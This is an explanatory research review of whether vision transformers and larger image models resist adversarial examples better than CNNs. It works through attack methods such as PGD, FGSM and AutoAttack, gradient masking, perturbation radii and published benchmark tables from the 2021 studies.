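# Are vision transformers and larger vision models inherently more robust to adversarial attack?

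## What the question means and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that attackers cannot find such pictures for it. Until about 2020, the strongest image classifiers were mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The vision transformer (ViT), which takes its design from language models, then became competitive, and in 2021 several research groups reported that it withstood adversarial examples better than CNNs did. Similar reports appeared about models pretrained on more data.

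Vision transformers and larger vision models are not inherently more robust to attacks designed for the specific model. After ordinary training, both transformers and CNNs drop to about zero accuracy when such an attack can change each pixel value by a few grey levels out of 255. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, concludes that vision transformers often cope better than CNNs with natural image corruptions but remain as vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) interprets the earlier comparisons similarly. Some differences remain, mostly when the changes are very small or the attacker lacks the model's weights. Their importance depends on how robustness is measured.

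### How a CNN and a vision transformer process an image

A CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, and its output is a map of where a certain pattern occurs. The next layer applies its filters to those maps, so the patterns progress from edges to textures to parts of objects. The same filter is used everywhere, so a pattern that moves in the image also moves in the map. Each output depends on a small neighbourhood, so distant parts of the image influence each other only after several layers. ResNet, the usual CNN in this debate, dates from 2015. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a CNN that borrows many design details from transformers but has no attention.

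The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting an image of H by W pixels into square tiles with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² tiles. A 224 by 224 image cut into 16 by 16 tiles gives 196 of them. Each tile holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns these into a vector called a token. The network adds a position vector to each token and puts one extra token in front. The final state of this extra token goes to the classifier.

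The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, the operation that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer. Every token yields three vectors through learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ is a table of the match between every query and every key, with 197 by 197 numbers in the example above. The table is divided by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, and softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens. Without the division by √d, the matches would grow with d, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, and its gradient would nearly vanish. The division was meant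 to help training, but it also matters for attacks, since most of them follow gradients. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processes every token separately. The "Base" model has 12 such layers and 86 million weights, and the "Large" model has 24 layers and 307 million weights.

In a vision transformer, one tile can affect every other tile in the first layer. According to Mondal and Jagtap, researchers initially thought that this might make transformers harder to disturb. It was just as plausible that it would make them easier to disturb, since a corrupted tile can also affect all the others directly.

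With this design, the network has to learn from data most of what a CNN has built in about neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when they trained their model on ImageNet, the standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size unless they regularised it strongly. When pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best CNNs.

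### The attacker's problem

Let x be an image, y its true label and L the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is called the radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to ε. Other budgets exist, such as the adversarial patch, where the attacker may change a small region by any amount but nothing outside it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. Attack success rate, which some papers call fooling rate, is the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies under it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%.

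Backpropagation, the procedure that trains a network, also computes how the loss changes with each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, uses this over and over:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. Evaluators usually run tens of steps, often from several random starting points. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. That would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, but it is not, so FGSM misses adversarial examples that PGD finds.

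PGD can also miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD achieved little until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant.

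Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth (Square) uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack is not tailored to the particular model under attack, and they offered it as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack.

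Every robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. So when PGD finds fewer adversarial examples for a transformer than for a CNN, robust accuracy alone does not show whether the transformer has fewer or PGD is worse at finding them.

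### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and either queries the model or uses a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on a substitute model and applying them to the target.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) shows how much this matters in a small test on 200 ImageNet images at a radius of 4/255. Under the Square attack, a plain vision transformer kept 18% accuracy and a ResNet-18 kept 2%. Under a form of PGD that estimates gradients from queries, the figures were 60% and 23%. With true gradients, which require access to the weights, both models fell to 0% and the transformer's lead disappeared. The test also doesn't establish that attention produced the lead, because ResNet-18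 is a small CNN and was less accurate than the transformer even on clean images.

The main experiment in that paper is about gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack, so the model looks robust although adversarial examples exist. Boytsov and colleagues added a small denoising front end to the same transformer and trained the front end for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. Clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. Accuracy rose from 0% to 79% under PGD and was 48% under the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. When they computed the gradients as though the front end were absent, the attack found the adversarial examples and accuracy fell to 0%.

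That last step was an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular model or defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, though the defences' inventors had already tried some adaptive attack on nearly all of them. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the inventors' own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Vision transformers are not defences and were not built to hide their gradients, but researchers had developed the standard attacks largely on CNNs, and gradients that pass through attention can misdirect those attacks.

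There are symptoms to look for. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks;
- an attack with no limit on the radius still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger radius does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not catch every case, but evaluators came to use it as a sufficient test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot be conclusive. A model that shows none of the symptoms may still score well because of poor gradients.

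One method has held up comparatively well. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, which PGD solves approximately during training, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting adversarial examples. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and six of those seven fell to 9% accuracy or less under attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at a radius of about 8/255. The question about "inherent" robustness concerns models without adversarial training, because testing models with it would measure the effect of the training.

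### One scale for the radii

Some papers state the radius on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and others use grey levels from 0 to 255. The mixed scales make it hard to see how much the radii differ between experiments.

| Radius, pixel values from 0 to 1 | In grey levels | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0.26/255 | smallest radius in early comparisons |
| 0.0039 | 1/255 | one grey level |
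| 0.01 | about 2.6/255 | upper end of some early comparisons |
| 0.0157 | 4/255 | common test on ImageNet |
| 0.031 | about 8/255 | common test on CIFAR-10 |
| 0.062 | about 16/255 | large end of the range |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, uses the tests at 4/255 and 8/255. The top row allows a change of only 0.26 of a grey level. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the picture rounds every value back to what it was. An attack at that radius therefore works only for an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers into the network. It can still show which of two models is further from a mistake, but only over very short distances.

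The ranking of models can change with the perturbation radius, so calling one "more robust" means little unless the radius is given. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on a small and a large ViT at very small radii. At 0.26/255, the small model had the higher accuracy under attack, 48.1% to 46.6%. At about 0.77/255, the large model did, 8.5% to 6.0%. At 2.6/255, every model in the study, transformer or CNN, was within 0.1 points of zero, too close to rank.

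### Attacks and distribution shift

"Robust" can also mean robust to distribution shift, and this second meaning causes more confusion than the units do. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that nobody optimised against the model, such as fog, blur, a different camera, or drawings in place of photographs. Researchers measure robustness to it by running the classifier on a fixed set of such images, the same for every model, and averaging the errors. Adversarial accuracy is closer to a worst case, because the attacker searches around each image for changes that make the particular model fail. Good performance under distribution shift therefore doesn't guarantee good adversarial accuracy.

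Researchers sometimes use the terms "adversarial" and "attack" for tests of shift. ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that are hard for classifiers, is described as a set of "natural adversarial examples". *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) evaluates models under six kinds of "black-box attack", but these include random perturbations, masks, standard image corruptions and changes of style, which this report treats as tests of shift.

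*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) shows what a study of shift can and cannot settle. By then, most papers reported that transformers were more robust to shift, and they often attributed this to self-attention. Pinto and colleagues thought the comparisons were unfair, partly because the CNNs were old. They compared two CNN families, BiT (large ResNets) and ConvNeXt, with two transformer families, ViT and Swin (which restricts attention to local windows). Almost all tests used published models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

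Pinto and colleagues tested whether attention keeps a model from taking shortcuts. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, for example of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. After training, they replaced one half at random. Nearly all models stayed above 99% accuracy with random photographs but fell to about 48%, roughly chance, with random digits. Transformers and CNNs had both learned the digit and ignored the photograph. The large ViT was a slight exception, scoring 96% with random photographs and 53% with random digits.

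Results on real images were mixed. The largest ConvNeXt was the most accurate model on all four shifted versions of ImageNet, beating the best transformer by half a point to four points. Swapping the background for one from another class lowered the ConvNeXts' accuracy by about 3 to 3.5 points and the transformers' by 4 to 4.5. But the large ViT was the best at recognising objects with misleading texture, at 47% against 37% for the best CNNs. ViTs were the best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, meaning their confidence most closely matched their accuracy. Swin models were the best calibrated on three of the shifted sets, and a ConvNeXt on the fourth.

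Even the choice of metric could make one model look clearly better than another. On one common metric for detecting images from outside the known classes, the large ViT scored 65 and the smallest BiT scored 23. When the labels "inside" and "outside" were swapped, they scored 98 and 90. On a metric that is unaffected by swapping the labels, the large ViT and the largest ConvNeXt scored almost the same, at 90.6 and 90.0.

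Pinto and colleagues concluded there was "no clear winner", which weakens the idea that attention by itself yields sounder features. But this doesn't settle the question of adversarial robustness, because their tests didn't include PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack that searches for each model's weak points.

### Three claims in one question

"Inherently more robust" can mean that the architecture helps, so that a transformer is harder to attack than a CNN of the same size, trained in the same way on the same data. It can also mean that size helps, so that larger models within a family are harder to attack than smaller ones. Or it can mean that pretraining data helps, regardless of the network's architecture or size. Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own comparison.

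Off-the-shelf models rarely allow a clean comparison of architectures. Because transformers benefit so much from large datasets, a typical published ViT has been trained on far more images than a typical published ResNet. Pinto and colleagues point to an earlier study of image corruptions that compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. Any gap found that way cannot be attributed to architecture alone. DeiT, a vision transformer trained without extra data, allows a cleaner comparison. Even then, giving both architectures the same training may not be fair, because a recipe that suits one can handicap the other. Pinto and colleagues therefore kept each family's own recipe, so their results show practitioners what to expect from available models but cannot isolate the effect of attention.

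Model size is also ambiguous, since it can mean the number of weights or the amount of computation. Two large ViTs that differ only in tile size each have about 305 million weights, but the one with 16-pixel tiles needs about four times as much computation as the one with 32-pixel tiles. Pretraining data differs in kind as well as amount. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images without labels. Both serve as encoders, networks that turn an image into features that other systems build on. An attacker who can disturb those features may not need to know what those systems do with them.

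## The first studies of 2021 and their very small perturbations

The claim that vision transformers are harder to attack comes mainly from two March 2021 papers, one by Shao and colleagues and one by Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) at Google. The Google paper, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs with ResNets. Both groups used existing models instead of training their own, and attacked them on 1,000 ImageNet images. Both found cases where a transformer kept much more accuracy than a CNN when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most one grey level. They disagreed on whether larger models and more pretraining data improve robustness.

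### A lead measured in fractions of a grey level

Under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.26/255, Shao and colleagues' small transformer (ViT-S/16, with 16-pixel tiles) kept 48.1% accuracy, while a 50-layer ResNet (ResNet50-32x4d) kept 13.2%. That 35-point gap is large for two networks not trained to resist attack.

The 35-point gap disappears as the perturbation radius grows. ViT-S/16's accuracy under attack fell to 6.0% at 0.77/255, 0.5% at about 1.3/255 and 0.0% at 2.6/255. The common ImageNet test uses a radius of 4/255, almost sixteen times the radius at which the gap was measured.

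These figures can be read in terms of each image's distance to its nearest adversarial example. Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of images whose distance is greater than that radius. For the transformer, nearly every image has an adversarial example within 1.3 grey levels. At 0.26 grey levels (0.26/255), most images already have one for the CNN, but only about half do for the transformer. Both distances are tiny, but the small difference between them produces a large difference in accuracy when the models are tested at 0.26/255.

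Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also concluded that transformers are more robust, and their results allow an estimate of the extra distance. They ran 20-step PGD at five radii on images from a 2017 attack competition. Their success rates include images that the model got wrong before the attack, so subtracting them from 100% gives robust accuracy:

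| Radius | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| 0.1/255 | 77.4% | 64.2% |
| 0.3/255 | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| 1/255 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The transformer did about as well at 0.5/255 as the ResNet did at 0.3/255, and about as well at 1/255 as the ResNet did at 0.5/255. An attacker therefore needs a radius up to twice as large to have the same effect on the transformer. The difference between these two models is real, but it is at most half a grey level. When Benz and colleagues instead looked for a single perturbation of up to 10/255 that would work on all images, it fooled ViT-B/16 on 93.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 91.9%.

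They also noticed that at 0.1/255 some transformers looked worse than the CNNs. Much of this is probably because they counted images that the models had already misclassified before the attack. A large ViT trained only on ImageNet misclassified 44.9% of the images at that radius, against 35.8% for ResNet-50, but before the attack it had already misclassified 20.8%, against 7.0% for the ResNet. If those images stayed misclassified, the attack turned about 30% of the ViT's correct answers into errors and about 31% of the ResNet's.

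Attacks that don't use the model's gradients make poor gradients less likely as a full explanation for the transformer's lead. Benz and colleagues ran one such attack, the Boundary Attack, on 100 images. It uses only the predicted label and searches for the smallest change to the image that alters that label. The change it found, measured as a Euclidean length over all pixel values, was 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. A gradient attack that also minimises this length found changes of only 0.47 and 0.37, respectively. The Boundary Attack therefore stopped far from the nearest adversarial examples, and further from them on the transformer. As a result, it overstates the gap between the models. The transformer required a change more than twice as large as ResNet-50 did under the Boundary Attack, but only about a quarter larger under the gradient attack.

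Shao and colleagues also found that the transformer had higher certified accuracy, the share of images for which one can prove that no change within a given distance alters the model's label. Poor gradients cannot explain this result, because the proof involves no attack. However, the proof applies to a version of the model that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, not to the original model.

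Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that ViTs are more robust than CNNs. But under PGD at 1/255, the ResNets they tested did better than ViT-B/16, and at 4/255 every model misclassified 98% to 100% of the images.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, later attributed contradictions in this literature to the choice of radius. They cited one benchmark that found transformers more robust than CNNs and another study, using different radii, that found no added robustness. They address this by plotting accuracy over a range of radii, which would have shown both the early lead and its disappearance on one graph.

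### Google's test at one grey level

Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the radius at 1/255 and varied the models. They tested ViT-B and ViT-L, each with 16-pixel and 32-pixel tiles, and ResNets of several depths and widths (a "50x3" ResNet has 50 layers and three times the usual number of channels). Each model came in three versions: one trained only on ImageNet, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and one pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. Both pretrained versions were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

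The attacks were FGSM and a version of PGD with eight steps of an eighth of a grey level. Eight such steps add up to exactly one grey level, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way. These are the accuracies that remained under PGD:

| Model | Weights | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
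| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |

Among the models trained on ImageNet alone, every transformer beat every ResNet, including a ResNet with eleven times as many weights as ViT-B. The transformers lost this lead with JFT-300M, where the large transformers and large ResNets all scored between 17% and 20% and ViT-B/16 scored lowest. With 1,000 images, the standard error on a figure near 18% is about 1.2 points, so the order of the large models in that column means very little. The fall of ViT-B/16 from 14.3% to 5.4% is much larger than that error.

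The same paper found nearly the opposite pattern under distribution shift, where ViTs generally trailed comparable ResNets when training data was scarce and overtook them when it was plentiful. Predicting the attack results from the shift results would therefore have been wrong in both cases.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues summarised the attack results as showing that larger models tend to be more robust and that pretraining on larger datasets helps. The table mostly supports this for ResNets, all four of which kept more accuracy under attack with JFT-300M than with ImageNet alone. For transformers, the effect of model size depended on the pretraining data, and the effect of more data depended on the model. ViT-L was slightly less robust than ViT-B with ImageNet alone, but much more robust with either larger dataset. Each increase in data made ViT-L/16 more robust and both versions of ViT-B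 less robust, even though ViT-B/16's accuracy on clean images rose from 77.8% to 85.6% over the same range.

They also reported that, among the models pretrained on JFT-300M, size brought diminishing returns under PGD beyond about 300 million weights. The ResNets scored 13.4% with 207 million weights, 19.5% with 401 million and 17.9% with 965 million. This is weak evidence for a plateau, because only four models have more than 300 million weights, and both of the transformers among them have 307 million. The group left the larger ViT-H out of the attack tests because it takes images of a different size, so the experiment didn't cover transformers with more than 307 million weights.

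FGSM gave a different ranking. Among the models pretrained on JFT-300M, each ResNet beat the transformer that Bhojanapalli and colleagues paired it with, by 5.6 to 14.3 points. They suspected that the cause was the ViT's first layer, which applies a single large linear map to each tile. They suggested that this layer's gradient already describes a pattern coordinated across a whole tile, so one step along it does more damage than one step against a ResNet. The ResNets lost this advantage when the attack took several steps, so testing with FGSM alone could have led an evaluator to conclude that CNNs were more robust.

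They were cautious in their own conclusion and called both kinds of model "equally vulnerable" to PGD, although the perturbations looked different and those made for one family rarely fooled the other.

Eight steps may also have been too few. For ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the eight-step Google attack left 16.2% accuracy at 1/255, while the 20-step attack by Benz and colleagues left 4.2% at the same radius. The comparison isn't strict, because the two groups used different test images and image sizes (384 pixels a side at Google, 224 for Benz and colleagues). But if PGD needed more steps, some of the differences in the table reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each model rather than how large a perturbation is needed to fool it.

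### Why the studies disagree about size and data

Shao and colleagues found no gain from pretraining CNNs on as many as 940 million images, whereas the Google ResNets gained from pretraining. But the two groups tested different kinds of pretraining. Google's ResNets were trained on labelled collections, and the versions of each one share an architecture and a broadly similar recipe, so each row of the table is a fairly clean comparison. The CNN with 940 million images was trained on Instagram photographs and their hashtags, with a method that an ordinary ResNet does not use. Comparing the two therefore changes the training method as well as the amount of data.

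Benz and colleagues also tested an Instagram-pretrained ResNet-50, and their results agree with those of Shao and colleagues. Pretraining raised its clean accuracy from 93.0% to 96.3%, but at 0.3/255 its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 13.7% for the ordinary version. More data therefore seems to have improved robustness in one line of CNNs but not in another. It's hard to tell from these experiments whether the labels, the training method or the architecture made the difference.

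The findings for transformers are easier to reconcile, because Google's figures for ViT-B already contradict the general statement that pretraining helps. By the following year, scepticism about pretraining had become the usual view. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) describes pretraining on clean images as "commonly believed to be useless" for the adversarial robustness of ordinarily trained ViTs.

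Shao and colleagues found that ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, but the two models may have differed in training as well as size. The inventors of the ViT released Base, Large and Huge models. Aldahdooh and colleagues credit their ViT-S/16 to a software library by Ross Wightman, who is not one of the inventors. If Shao and colleagues used the same model, the two models they compared were trained with different recipes.

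Shao and colleagues report 75.7% accuracy on unaltered images for the Base model, ViT-B/16, while Aldahdooh and colleagues report 81.8% and Benz and colleagues 81.4% for models of the same name. The gap of about six points suggests that the groups used different weights or prepared the images differently. Either difference could also change accuracy under attack, so the small model's better result against the Base model is poor evidence that size doesn't help.

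Comparing the small and large ViTs in the same study is more informative, and it partly reconciles the study with Google's. The small model's lead at 0.26/255 was only about one standard error for 1,000 images, and at 0.77/255 the large model was ahead by 2.5 points. Google tested at 1/255, closer to the radius where the large model was ahead, and found that ViT-L did better than ViT-B after pretraining. The two groups may therefore disagree about size partly because they tested different radii. This has limited importance, though, because a 2.5-point lead near the bottom of the scale is of very little use to a defender.

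### What ready-made models cannot separate

None of these studies isolates the effect of attention, because the models they compare also differ in size, training data, augmentation (random crops, colour changes and other alterations to the training images) and length of training. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists further differences between ViTs and BiT, the ResNet family that Google used. ViTs use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and BiT does not. The two families also use different optimisers. BiT normalises its internal signals differently from ordinary ResNets, so "ResNet" does not refer to the same architecture in every study.

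Neither extra data nor size can be the sole cause of the lead. Benz and colleagues included a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, and at 0.3/255 it kept 31.7%, against 13.7% for ResNet-50. Google's ViT-B beat a far larger ResNet when both were trained only on ImageNet. That leaves the architecture and the training recipe. There is reason to suspect the recipe, because the transformers' lead in Google's table was largest with ImageNet alone, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that ViTs need strong regularisation to be competitive. Regularisation could have left images slightly further from the ViTs' decision boundaries without any help from attention, and Google's experiment doesn't test this.

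Shao and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that transformers rely less on fine detail. They also defended using public models that different developers had tuned separately, arguing that a common training recipe can handicap some architectures. They cited Paul and Chen's paper as a precedent, and Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both papers.

The test then partly measures the tuning. Benz and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own comparison, writing that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". Ruling them out requires retraining the models, and other groups soon began to train both kinds of network in the same way.

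Paul and Chen claimed more than the evidence on attacks supported. They asked whether ViTs could be "inherently more robust" and answered yes, based mostly on tests of distribution shift. Their PGD experiment used 100 images that both models classified correctly. During the attack, the loss of ViT-L/16 rose more slowly than that of a large BiT model. The radius was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is again 0.26/255. They also cited Bhojanapalli and colleagues as having studied the "improved robustness" of ViTs over ResNets against adversarial examples, among other things, but left out their finding that the two were equally vulnerable to PGD.

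Benz and colleagues ran one small experiment in which the training data were identical. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a plain fully connected network, each with just under 5 million weights, to tell an image of a vertical black stripe from an image of a horizontal one. Under one attack, the change needed to fool the network had a Euclidean length of 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT.

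Benz and colleagues proposed that a CNN responds to a stripe wherever it appears, so an attacker can spread faint stripes over the whole picture and each one will affect the output. The fully connected network responds only to a stripe in the centre. If that is right, the difference comes more from a weakness of convolution than from a strength of attention, since a network with neither did almost as well as the ViT. Benz and colleagues called the link vague, and two images are weak evidence for it.

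A second attack in the same experiment needed changes of 17.4 to fool the CNN, 25.4 for the fully connected network and 60.0 for the ViT. But the first attack had fooled the ViT with a change of 27.8, so the second attack greatly overestimated the change needed. Its error was far larger on the ViT than on either of the other networks.

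## The same models under stronger attacks and under attacks made on other models

The first studies measured a lead for transformers of at most about half a grey level. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used far larger radii of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet. They found no useful lead against an attacker who has the model's weights, but a large difference between transformers and CNNs when the attacker has to make the adversarial examples on another model. Later work has mostly been about how much of that difference comes from the models and how much from the attacks.

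### Six attacks with the weights known

Mahmood and colleagues compared ViTs, BiT models and ordinary ResNets. The ViTs and BiT models were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so extra data cannot explain a difference between those two families. Every model started at 100% accuracy because each attack ran on 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly.

FGSM and a 20-step PGD were two of the six attacks. A third, APGD, is one of the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The momentum iterative method (MIM) replaces the current gradient in PGD with a running sum:

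gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and each step follows the sign of g. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. BPDA is meant for models with a layer that blocks gradients, and puts a smooth approximation in place of that layer when it computes them. The ImageNet results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD |
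|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 224-pixel images | 82.0% | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 512-pixel images | 85.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 79.9% | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the six attacks found an adversarial example for every image on every model. Results on CIFAR-10 were slightly less uniform. MIM left ViT-L/16 with 5.9% accuracy and PGD left it with 1.2%, while both attacks reduced every CNN to zero. C&W and APGD reduced ViT-L/16 to zero as well, so testing with only MIM and PGD might have made it look slightly more robust than the CNNs.

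Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check that self-attention was not masking gradients. This seems a poor check, because a ViT has no layer that blocks gradients and BPDA did worse than PGD on every model in the table. Better evidence is that attacks using the true gradients succeeded on every image, which misleading gradients would have prevented.

A column of zeros can't rank the models. The transformers may still have their small extra margin, but it gives no protection at 16/255.

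### A size effect that only FGSM shows

PGD reduced every model's accuracy to zero, at the same radius and on the same kind of images as FGSM. The FGSM results alone would support the conclusions that larger models are more robust and that the best CNN is about twice as robust as the best transformer. Under FGSM, BiT-M-R50x1 kept 28.7% accuracy and BiT-M-R152x4, with roughly 40 times as many weights, kept 60.9%. The larger model also did better among the ResNets and among the ViTs.

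Here FGSM takes one step of the full 16 grey levels, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every 0.8 of a grey level. A high FGSM score with a PGD score of zero therefore gives some information about the shape of the loss over a long straight step, but very little about whether adversarial examples exist.

A figure in the same paper could lead readers to the same mistake. Mahmood and colleagues moved one ImageNet photograph along the gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped the label each model returned. BiT-M-R152x4 returned the correct label everywhere on its map. They linked this to the model's size, citing earlier work in which larger networks resisted attack better. But the map covers only two of more than a hundred thousand directions, and APGD found a successful direction for each of the 1,000 test images.

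Even under FGSM, the larger BiT was not consistently more robust. On CIFAR-10, it kept 85.2% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the smaller one. On CIFAR-100, with the same two architectures and attack radius, it kept only 1.2%, compared with 36.0% for the smaller one.

### How often an attack on one model fools another

Mahmood and colleagues measured the success of transfer attacks with a transfer rate. For a source model i (the attacker's substitute) and a target j, they took m images that both models classify correctly and computed

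t(i→j) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[ Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Aᵢ is the attack run on the source, Cⱼ is the label the target predicts, and the bracket equals 1 when the target is wrong. They used 1,000 images per pair, tried FGSM, PGD and MIM, and kept the highest of the three rates.

On ImageNet, examples made on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time. In the other direction the rate was 34.3%. With the 224-pixel ViT-L/16, the asymmetry was larger still, at 8.4% and 40.0%. A few more pairs help in reading these numbers:

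| Source | Target ViT-B/16 | Target BiT-M-R50x1 | Target BiT-M-R152x4 | Target ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (224) | 90.9% | 40.0% | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | – | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 8.2% | 28.0% | – | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

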